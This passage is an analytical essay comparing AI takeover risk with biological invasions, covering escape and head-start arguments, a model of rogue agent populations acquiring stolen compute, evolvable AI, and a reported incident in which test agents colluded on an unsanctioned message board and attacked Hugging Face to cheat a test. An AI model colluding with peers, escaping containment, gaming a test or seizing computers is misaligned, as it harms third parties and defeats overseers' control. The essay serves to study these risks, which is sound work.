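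Lukas Finnveden added that several misaligned AIs might cooperate against people and divide the gains. Davidson asked why they would not side with people, since any one of them could expose the others for a reward. AIs plotting to overthrow the law also have less reason to trust each other than to trust people, who can make promises through courts they intend to preserve. Finnveden thought such deals were worth offering but doubted that people would credibly offer a large enough share of future resources. He also doubted that people could tell which AI was honest once all of them were far more capable than people.

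In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, argues against relying on a balance of power between AIs for safety. He says that people vary enormously, but AI companies use similar training methods, which could fail in similar ways. Training is also so expensive that most systems might derive from a few underlying models. And where attack is easier than defence, a few hostile AIs could do great harm even if most AIs were good. Amodei isn't predicting a takeover, as he doesn't think misalignment is inevitable or even probable.

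The defending AIs also have to be running when the attack comes. In a scenario exercise in Washington, according to a participant, the players responded to a rogue AI by shutting down every AI server in the world. That took months, and by then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers. The players mostly agreed that they had lost, because they had also switched off every AI that might have competed with it. This was only a game, and the players judged the outcome themselves, but it shows a problem with this version of the argument. People who rely on AIs for protection may have to keep giving them more power, and may be unable to switch them off when they no longer trust them.

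### No sudden lead

Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University, has argued since the 2000s that no single AI is likely to get far ahead of the rest. He points to companies and governments, many of which are already more powerful than any individual, and in some ways more intelligent, yet none has destroyed the world. He argues that law, competition, social norms and politics restrain them, even though outsiders seldom understand how they work inside. Hanson sees no clear reason why the same methods wouldn't work for AI.

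The exception would be "foom", in which an AI project that is tiny on a world scale improves itself so quickly that within hours to months it is more powerful than everyone else combined. It would have to become better at either innovation or theft than the rest of the world, including all other AI projects. Smart machines alone, or fast progress that everyone shared, would not be enough.

In 2023 Hanson put the probability of such a scenario at much less than 1%, because it requires several unlikely things at once:

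- The AI finds a way to improve itself that is far faster than any earlier method.
- The method works for a very wide range of tasks and keeps working through enormous gains.
- The AI becomes an agent with its own goals, instead of remaining a tool.
- Those goals change radically as it grows.
- Its owners don't notice, although they test and monitor a very profitable product.

If each of these five conditions had an independent one-in-three chance, all five would hold about 0.4% of the time. But they may not be independent, since an AI that was good at improving itself would probably improve both quickly and broadly. If the first two conditions always occurred together, the figure would be about 1.2%. Estimates of this kind depend heavily on how the conditions are divided and how closely they are linked.

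Critics also question whether past trends are a guide. They say economic history would be little help in predicting the effects of a nuclear bomb, which depend on physics. They argue that an AI might similarly cross a threshold beyond which each improvement made the next one easier, and could then build a productive economy of its own. They also doubt that the AI's owners would notice its growth, because serious software flaws have gone undetected for years. Heartbleed, a flaw in software that protects much of the internet's traffic, went unnoticed for about two years, and Log4Shell for about seven. Hanson replies that critics can't assume the AI would deceive its owners, because it would not yet be clever enough to do so when its growth began.

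Hanson's version resembles Ted Case's simulations, in which newcomers with traits from the same distribution as the residents' usually failed.

### How long a head start lasts

Even if a new AI did grow faster than its rivals, it might start with so little that they had plenty of time to respond. Suppose the incumbents have R times the newcomer's resources, and that both sides grow exponentially at rates g_old and g_new. The incumbents' lead shrinks by a constant percentage each year, so the newcomer catches up after:

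Time to parity = ln(R) / (g_new − g_old)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. The table gives the result for two head starts and three gaps in growth rate.

| Gap in growth rate (per year) | R = 100 | R = 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 92 years | 276 years |
| 0.69 (the newcomer doubles relative to the incumbents every year) | 6.6 years | 20 years |
| 8.3 (it doubles relative to them every month) | 6.6 months | 20 months |

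Making the incumbents' head start 10,000 times as large only triples the time the newcomer needs to catch up. The gap in growth rates matters much more. If the incumbents grow as fast as the newcomer, it never catches up, which is why Hanson and the critics argue so much about whether one AI could improve faster than all the others.

The formula assumes that growth rates stay constant. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, Buterin explained that when every AI grows exponentially at the same rate, the ratios of power between them don't change, but when growth rates rise, a small lead widens. Suppose that each year a system grows by 10% for every unit of resources it has. A system that starts with 2 units will have about 8.2 after five years, while one that starts with 1 will have about 1.8, so the larger system goes from twice the size of the smaller one to more than four times. Rising growth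 rates help incumbents against a newcomer that starts small, but they help a newcomer that is already the most advanced system. Buterin's worst case is a single discovery that gives one project a sudden jump and lets it make the next discoveries before anyone else.

In ecological terms, a head start resembles a priority effect, in which residents hold off a newcomer because they are already numerous.

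In 2021 Mark Xu, drawing on interviews with Carl Shulman, questioned how the head start should be measured. In their example, a company called Alpha spends a trillion dollars to create an AI called Alice, which escapes by copying itself onto the internet. The escaped copy may grow faster, because Alpha has to spend resources on keeping its own copy under control. But Alpha starts with between 100 and a million times as many resources, which suggests that the escaped copy would need to grow far faster to catch up.

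Xu compares Alice to an employee who leaves a trillion-dollar hedge fund with $100 million, a ten-thousandth of the fund's money. If the employee's wealth doubled every year relative to the fund's, catching up would take 13 years. With ordinary returns of 10% a year against the fund's 5%, it would take nearly two centuries.

But the employee also knows the fund's trading strategies and could sell them to a competitor. If that knowledge is included, the employee might take closer to 10% of the fund's value than 0.01%. That would cut the effective head start from 10,000 to 10 and, in the faster case, the time to parity from 13 years to just over three.

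Alice would be in a similar position, because the escaped copy contains what Alpha spent a trillion dollars to create. To estimate what the copy would be worth to a rival company, Beta, that could buy it, Xu assumes that a monopoly on Alice would be worth one to three times the training cost, that competition between Alpha and Beta would halve the total profits, and that Beta would win 10% to 50% of the market. Alice would then be worth between $50 billion and $750 billion to Beta. (Xu gives the upper figure as $1.5 trillion, but the stated assumptions yield half that.) If AI were a large part of the world economy by then, Alice would start with immense wealth to trade.

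The reply uses part of the resistance argument against it, since a world with more competitors also has more potential buyers. But Xu notes that laws against pirated technology and distrust of a runaway AI could lower the sale price. A reader added that two sellers of the same software might undercut each other until little profit remained, which would make the copy worth much less to Beta.

Kokotajlo objected that even this calculation gives too much weight to wealth. Hernán Cortés, Francisco Pizarro and Afonso de Albuquerque each conquered far larger populations with small forces. Alpha's own copy of Alice might also refuse to help, or secretly work for the escaped copy, in which case some of the resources counted as Alpha's would effectively be Alice's.

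### How species cause extinctions

In a 2023 article in the magazine *Noema*, Richards, Agüera y Arcas and two other AI researchers use ecology to argue that a hostile AI is unlikely to wipe out humanity. They reject the idea that more intelligent species naturally eliminate less intelligent ones. They know of no example apart from extinctions that humans caused, but they do know of cases where less intelligent species helped eliminate more intelligent ones. In the Late Devonian, more than 350 million years ago, the spread of plants probably changed the atmosphere and contributed to the loss of three-quarters of all species, many of them more intelligent than plants.

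They argue that one species eliminates another by competing for resources, by hunting or over-consuming it, or by changing its environment, and that AI can do none of these by itself. People provide its electricity, chips and buildings, it has no body to hunt with, and its effect on the climate depends on what people build. A superintelligent AI would presumably recognise that it depends on people and protect them, so cooperation is more likely to develop than competition.

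Richards and colleagues accept that this could change if machines took over every step from mining to chip-making, or if governments gave AI control of weapons of mass destruction. But they expect full automation to take a long time, giving people many chances to notice the danger and intervene. To address the worry that an AI might manipulate people into building what it needs, they recommend better education and tools against manipulation.

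This version resembles the view that newcomers usually join a community without eliminating its residents.

A published reply argues that AI's current need for people offers no lasting protection. Countries that compete for wealth and military strength have reason to hand more of their infrastructure to AI, and each step makes AI less dependent on people. An AI could also cooperate until it no longer needed them. The reply adds that small differences in intelligence may seldom decide which species survives, but the difference between humans and other animals has been large enough to put many of them at our mercy. The two sides disagree more about how long AI will need people, and whether people would stop handing over infrastructure in time, than about how extinctions happen.

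### When the newcomers are the crowd

In all these versions, a hostile AI arrives among many established agents. Grace (2026), in *AI: cognitive labor glut + new guys*, suggests a different picture, in which AI is itself the source of the many agents. Grace uses "guy" to mean anyone or anything that acts in the world to advance its own goals. Until now, nearly all the guys that mattered were human, so their number could not grow very fast. But companies can create new AI agents almost at will, and they have good reason to, because an agent that works by itself is worth more than a tool that a person must operate.

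Grace adds that people don't know what these new agents value or how far their values differ from ours. AI will also make thinking plentiful and easy to get, and the AIs may end up controlling most of the new thinking. Grace doubts that any one of these changes would threaten human survival by itself, but worries about them all coming at once.

The ecological parallel is propagule pressure, since newcomers that would fail in small numbers may succeed when enough of them arrive.

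On this view, having many capable agents in the world is not reassuring by itself. If most of them are new AIs, they might restrain a hostile one, as Roko expects, or they might be the newcomers people have to worry about.

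## Do the conditions that decide biological invasions hold for AI agents?

Hendrycks (2023) raised an earlier version of Grace's worry that new AIs could soon make up most of the world's agents, and compared AIs to an invasive species. In *Natural Selection Favors AIs over Humans*, he argued that AIs meet the conditions for natural selection because they vary, developers build new versions from old ones, and some versions spread more than others. He predicted that companies and armies that fear losing to rivals will adopt whichever AIs get the most done, even if those AIs deceive people or make themselves hard to switch off. He expected people to end up as "a displaced, second-class species".

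This differs from the takeover that the resistance argument rules out. Hendrycks agreed with that argument that a fanatical AI, such as one whose only goal was to make paperclips, would do badly among other AIs that didn't share its goal. But he expected competition between AIs to harm people gradually, whereas according to the resistance argument it protects them.

For the comparison with species to be useful, the conditions that decide invasions in nature need counterparts among AI agents. There are rough ones:

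| Condition | Among species | Among AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Overlap with residents | the same food, light or space | the same chips, electricity, money, customers or attention |
| Enemies | predators, herbivores and diseases | security companies, police and rival AIs |
| Unused resources | nitrogen or light that no resident takes | idle or badly guarded computers |
| Disturbance | fire, flood or ploughing | an outage, a war or an order that shuts down many AIs |
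| Isolation | sea or mountains | closed networks and test environments |
| Number of arrivals | founders, and separate introductions | copies running at once, and separate escapes |

### Overlap with residents

A newcomer species gets in by being different from the residents or better than them. All AI agents need chips and electricity, so they share at least some needs with one another. They also share needs with people. According to the HUN-REN Centre for Ecological Research's *AI species evolving like organisms may soon emerge*, an AI that copied itself efficiently would eventually divert resources that people need to survive.

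*The Digital Ecosystem of Beliefs* (Bossens, Feng and Ong, 2024) simulates AIs and people competing for one shared resource, attention on a social network. When the AIs sent messages faster than people, adapted faster and had more influence over what the network recommended, they received 80% to 95% of the views. The researchers built these advantages into the simulation, so the result shows how much they would help, but not whether real AIs have them. AIs designed to spread propaganda typically persuaded half of the simulated people to adopt an extreme belief, and up to 85% when each person believed only a few channels. Trusting a wider range of sources gave some protection, somewhat as diversity helps a meadow resist weeds.

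Overlap is harder to measure for AI agents than for species, because the same AI can write software and trade shares on the same day, while a grass can't switch from taking up nitrogen to catching insects. Two agents that need the same resource also aren't always rivals. A newcomer can pay for computer time, which may leave the computer's owner better off, and companies can build more data centres when demand rises.

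### Enemies

An AI that escapes from its developer leaves behind some of its enemies, the staff who monitor it and can switch it off. But studies of enemy release suggest also comparing the enemies a newcomer faces with those its new neighbours face. Police and security companies may hunt an escaped AI, but they don't hunt AIs that work lawfully for their owners. The escaped AI could therefore be freer than it was in the laboratory and still be at a disadvantage to the lawful AIs around it.

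Computer viruses and worms provide the longest record of software that spreads against opposition. A contributor to a discussion on the philosopher Maarten Boudry's website points out that viruses and worms have been spreading since the 1980s and can reach billions of machines, yet they have not taken over the internet. A whole industry works to contain them. So enemies can hold back self-copying software for decades without eliminating it. The record is weaker evidence about AI agents, because an ordinary worm can't study a defence and invent a way around it.

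Defenders of computers also have abilities that no predator has. A security company that discovers a new attack can describe it to other companies within hours and send a repair to millions of machines, while birds on Guam could not warn those on Saipan about snakes. Developers can retrain a defending AI against a particular threat, but a species may need many generations to evolve a defence. A capable newcomer could also learn quickly, so these abilities don't settle which side would win.

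Hendrycks discussed an alliance of AIs that would restrain any dangerous one. He thought it could work only as long as no single AI was stronger than all the others combined. If the members conspired against people instead, their ability to cooperate would make things much worse.

### Unused resources and disturbance

Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, list several ways a group of rogue agents could grow. It might run more agents on stolen accounts, install freely available models on other people's computers, or copy itself to outside servers. Criminals already take over computers to mine cryptocurrency, which suggests that a newcomer could find machines to use.

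A resource is available to a plant if no other plant has taken it, but its availability to an AI agent depends more on whether anyone guards it. An intruder can run software on a computer that its owner is using, so resident agents could use every computer in the world and still leave many of them open to a newcomer.

The equivalent of a fire would be an event that removed or weakened many resident AIs at once. *The Next Ecology*, a forum post, reports that the US government suspended access to two leading models, Claude Fable and Mythos, from 12 to 30 June 2026 on national security grounds. A company that relied on either model to look for intruders would have had to replace it or go without one. Such a shutdown might not help a hostile newcomer, though, because it would also remove AIs that the newcomer could have recruited. Resident AIs can also recover faster than a burnt forest, which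 takes decades to regrow, because a company can restart them at full strength the same day.

### Isolation

AI companies try to keep the agents they are testing inside closed environments, but Axios' *AI's agent containment problem is getting harder* (2026) reports that they can no longer guarantee the agents will stay there. Physical distance gives little protection because software can cross an ocean in a fraction of a second. An agent that finds a way out can also tell other agents how to follow, which a snail that drifts to an island can't do for other snails.

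In nature, isolation also leaves residents without experience of certain enemies, and the newcomer often has no experience of the residents either. But developers train AIs on enormous amounts of human writing and software, so a new AI starts with a good deal of information about how people think, how they protect their computers and how earlier AIs behaved. The residents may have much less information about a model that did not exist a month earlier. Its developer can reduce this imbalance by testing it and publishing the results before release.

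### The number of arrivals

*Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond, Chan and colleagues, 2025) points out that a company pays once to train an AI and can then run millions of copies. Very few brown tree snakes founded the population on Guam, but an AI could arrive as thousands of copies on its first day. Since the copies come from one model, they may all have the same goals.

Crawley and Tanaka's model shows why the number of agents could matter. In it, a population of misaligned agents tries to gain access to more computers and use them to add agents. The population shrinks when agents run out of money for computing, lose access to a machine, or defenders shut them down. An existing AI that joins counts as an addition, just as a new copy does.

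In the first version, each agent works alone:

Change in agents per period = N × (κq − μ)

- N is the number of agents.
- q is the chance that one agent's attempt to add others succeeds.
- κ (kappa) is the average number of agents that a success adds.
- μ (mu) is the fraction of agents that the population loses per period.

The population grows if q is greater than μ/κ. If each success adds half an agent on average (κ = 0.5) and the population loses a tenth of its agents every period (μ = 0.1), the break-even chance is 0.1/0.5, or 20%. The size of the population makes no difference, because doubling it doubles both the additions and the losses.

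In the second version, all the agents work together on one attempt per period, and a success adds κ agents for every existing member. The equation is the same except that q becomes p(N), the chance that a group of N agents succeeds. This chance rises with N because more agents can explore more possibilities and share what they find.

Crawley and Tanaka treat the attempt as a search through a branching tree of choices. Each extra step of depth solves the same fraction of the cases that have so far failed, but it also multiplies the number of paths to explore. A group therefore needs many times as many members to search a little deeper, and its chance of success rises slowly:

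p(N) = 1 − (1 − p₀) × (N/N₀)^(−β)

Here p₀ is the success rate of a group of size N₀ that researchers have already tested. The collaboration gain, β (beta), measures how much extra members help. Each time the group doubles, its chance of failure shrinks by a factor of 2^β. Setting the group's chance of success equal to the break-even chance gives the size at which growth begins:

Threshold = N₀ × ((1 − p₀) / (1 − μ/κ))^(1/β)

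In Crawley and Tanaka's illustration, a group of 16 agents succeeds 10% of the time, the break-even chance is 20% and the collaboration gain is 0.035. The threshold is then about 463 agents:

| Agents | Chance of success | Average result |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 10.0% | the group shrinks |
| 64 | 14.3% | the group shrinks |
| 256 | 18.3% | the group shrinks |
| 463 | 20.0% | the group breaks even |
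| 1,024 | 22.2% | the group grows |

These values are illustrative, not measured. The threshold is a strong Allee effect, like the one officials exploit against the spongy moth. Individual agents are no better in the last row than in the first, but the small group dies out while the large one grows.

### How much the threshold can move

Small changes in the assumptions change the threshold a lot. Crawley and Tanaka estimated the collaboration gain from published results for 1, 4 and 16 agents on a test of exploiting known software flaws. The gain ranged from 0.025 to 0.069, depending on how much reasoning the agents did. With the other values from the illustration unchanged, the threshold would be about 1,780 agents for a gain of 0.025 and 88 for a gain of 0.069. But each estimate rests on three data points, and exploiting a known flaw is only one part of what a group must do to add agents.

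The loss rate matters even more. If defenders removed agents twice as fast, the break-even chance would be 40% and the formula would put the threshold at about 1.7 million agents instead of 463. If they removed agents half as fast, the original 16 would already break even. Nobody knows whether the formula holds for such large groups, but in this model a modest improvement in detection can raise the threshold a great deal.

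The threshold also describes growth on average, and a typical group may need to be larger. For example, a group of 1,000 agents with exactly the break-even chance of 20% would be expected to succeed in one period out of five. If it does, it grows by 40% once and shrinks by 10% four times, which leaves about 919 agents.

Crawley and Tanaka also examined what happens if agents cooperate less smoothly. If a shared bottleneck limits how much useful work the group can do, it may be unable to grow at any size. If extra agents get in one another's way, only medium-sized groups grow, between about 761 and 2,610 agents in one example.

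The model leaves out competing agents and any scarcity of computers or accounts, the two things the resistance argument most depends on. It therefore describes how a newcomer could grow without competition, and can't be used to judge whether resident agents would stop it. It also assumes that defenders catch the same fraction of a large group as of a small one, although a large group might attract more attention. The researchers note that κ and μ could change with population size, but their main model holds both constant.

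It does expose a weakness in safety testing, because a group that can't sustain itself at the size tested might do so at a larger size. OpenAI has run about 10,000 agents at once on a mathematical problem, but its published results on security-related tasks only cover groups of up to 16 agents. Crawley and Tanaka recommend that companies increase the number of agents gradually, in controlled environments, and measure how their combined abilities change.

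### When residents join the newcomer

Existing agents might join a hostile agent instead of opposing it, and the resistance argument depends on their opposition. In July 2026, OpenAI was running tens of thousands of agents in a test of hacking skills. About 1,200 of them, which were meant to work separately, found a way to communicate on an unsanctioned message board. About 700 then took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models.

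Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) examined the incident for METR, an independent evaluation group, in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Of 533 agents already active on the board, more than 90% quickly joined the attack, though some may have done so only briefly. The agents recognised that it was unethical and outside their task, but joined because they expected it to help the group cheat on the test and because they were generally inclined to help their "peers". A discussion of the investigation on the forum LessWrong mentions one agent that judged the activity malicious and refused to take part.

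These agents came from one company, ran on a few of its models and were taking the same test, which many of them could not pass honestly, so they were not independent residents. Agents working for competing owners would have had less reason to join. Still, the incident shows that a large number of agents is no protection in itself if most of them can be recruited.

Recruitment has no close counterpart in competition between species, since an invading grass can't turn its neighbours into invaders. Infection is a better parallel, because it turns a resident into a source of further infections. Argentine ants are another, since those from distant nests cooperate instead of fighting.

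Agents that run on the same model may also share weaknesses. Hammond and colleagues list this lack of variety among the risks of a world with many AI agents. Suppose a trick works on one model in ten, and 1,000 agents guard a network. If each agent runs on a different model, the trick will defeat about 100 of them, and the other 900 can respond. If they all run on the same model, the trick has a 90% chance of defeating none of them and a 10% chance of defeating them all. The average loss is the same, but one trick can remove the entire defence only if the agents share a model.

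The same weakness can hurt an attacker, since a defence that stops one copy should stop all the others. Hendrycks expected successful AIs to avoid this by producing slightly different versions of themselves. He compared this to sexual reproduction, which makes offspring less likely to share a fatal weakness.

### Agents that evolve

Some introduced species change after they arrive, as horseweed seems to have done. In *Evolvable AI* (April 2026), Müller, Steels and Szathmáry warned that AI systems may soon be able to evolve in the full Darwinian sense. They describe two ways this could happen. In the "breeder" scenario, people decide which AIs are good enough to copy and control the copying. In the "ecosystem" scenario, AIs reproduce in an open environment, and the versions that spread best become the most common, whether or not they serve people.

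Müller and colleagues argue that the ecosystem scenario would reliably produce cheating, parasitism and deception. They base this on biology and decades of experiments with digital organisms, in which these behaviours appeared even in very simple systems. An AI would therefore not need to be highly intelligent to be dangerous. The HUN-REN Centre's article gives the example of the rabies virus, which has no mind but manipulates the mammals it infects.

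Partial control might not prevent this. If people stop most AIs from copying themselves, the few they miss will be those best at escaping control, just as antibiotics leave behind the most resistant bacteria. Breeding made farm animals easier to manage, but AI developers select for intelligence, which could make an AI better at deceiving them. AIs could also pass on what they have learned and redesign themselves, so they might evolve much faster than any animal.

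Boudry thinks that Müller and colleagues exaggerate how close this danger is. In *Are the Brooms Multiplying Yet?*, he compares the breeder scenario to domestication and the ecosystem scenario to a domestic animal going feral. In Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026), he argues that selection alone doesn't make AIs selfish, because the result depends on which traits it rewards and who controls reproduction. A dog breeder who keeps only the gentlest puppies, for example, gets gentle dogs. But he and Friederich accept in *The Selfish Machine* that superintelligent AIs that reproduced without human supervision could be a grave danger.

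Müller, Steels and Szathmáry (2026), in *Reply to Boudry*, answer that even careful breeders can miss a rare but catastrophic flaw, because they judge a complex AI by its behaviour and can't test every situation. They add that AI systems have already copied themselves in experiments, in one case by breaking into other computers. They accept that evolution did not produce this copying, but think it could allow evolution to begin outside human control.

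These experiments support only part of their case. An AI that can copy itself has one of the abilities evolution requires, but there must also be many rounds of copying in which some variants outdo others. People still choose which AIs to train and sell, which is closer to the breeder scenario. Competition between companies could still favour harmful traits, as Hendrycks feared, because companies afraid of losing customers may not select for safety.

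Regulators would need measurements to tell when a system was moving from one scenario towards the other. *Evolvable AI needs operational risk thresholds* (Rana and Singh, 2026) proposes assessing how capable an AI and the system around it are of evolving together, instead of judging the model alone. *The Ecology of AI Risk* (Geist, Meyer and colleagues, 2026) illustrates how such an assessment could work by deriving three indicators of AI risk from ecologists' models of populations and ecosystems. Ecologists can check their indicators against thousands of recorded invasions, but nobody has a similar record for AI agents, so even a well-reasoned indicator may be a poor guide.

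### Law and ownership

People can own a computer without being strong enough to defend it, because the police and courts will act for them. Animals that defend a territory have no such help. Banks can also freeze a new AI's money, and companies can refuse to rent it machines, whereas native plants can't coordinate to deny water to an invasive one.

The law can also help a dangerous newcomer. The company that owns an AI has a legal right to run it, and the police will protect the company's servers as they would anyone else's. A dangerous AI could spread because customers wanted it, much as the harlequin ladybird spread with help from growers.

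Legal protection also depends on the people and systems that enforce it. A wealthy AI company could hire lawyers and lobby for different rules to avoid enforcement, but a species can't escape its natural enemies that way. And if police, courts and banks came to rely on the same few AI models as everyone else, a single flaw could disable the enforcers along with the people they protect.
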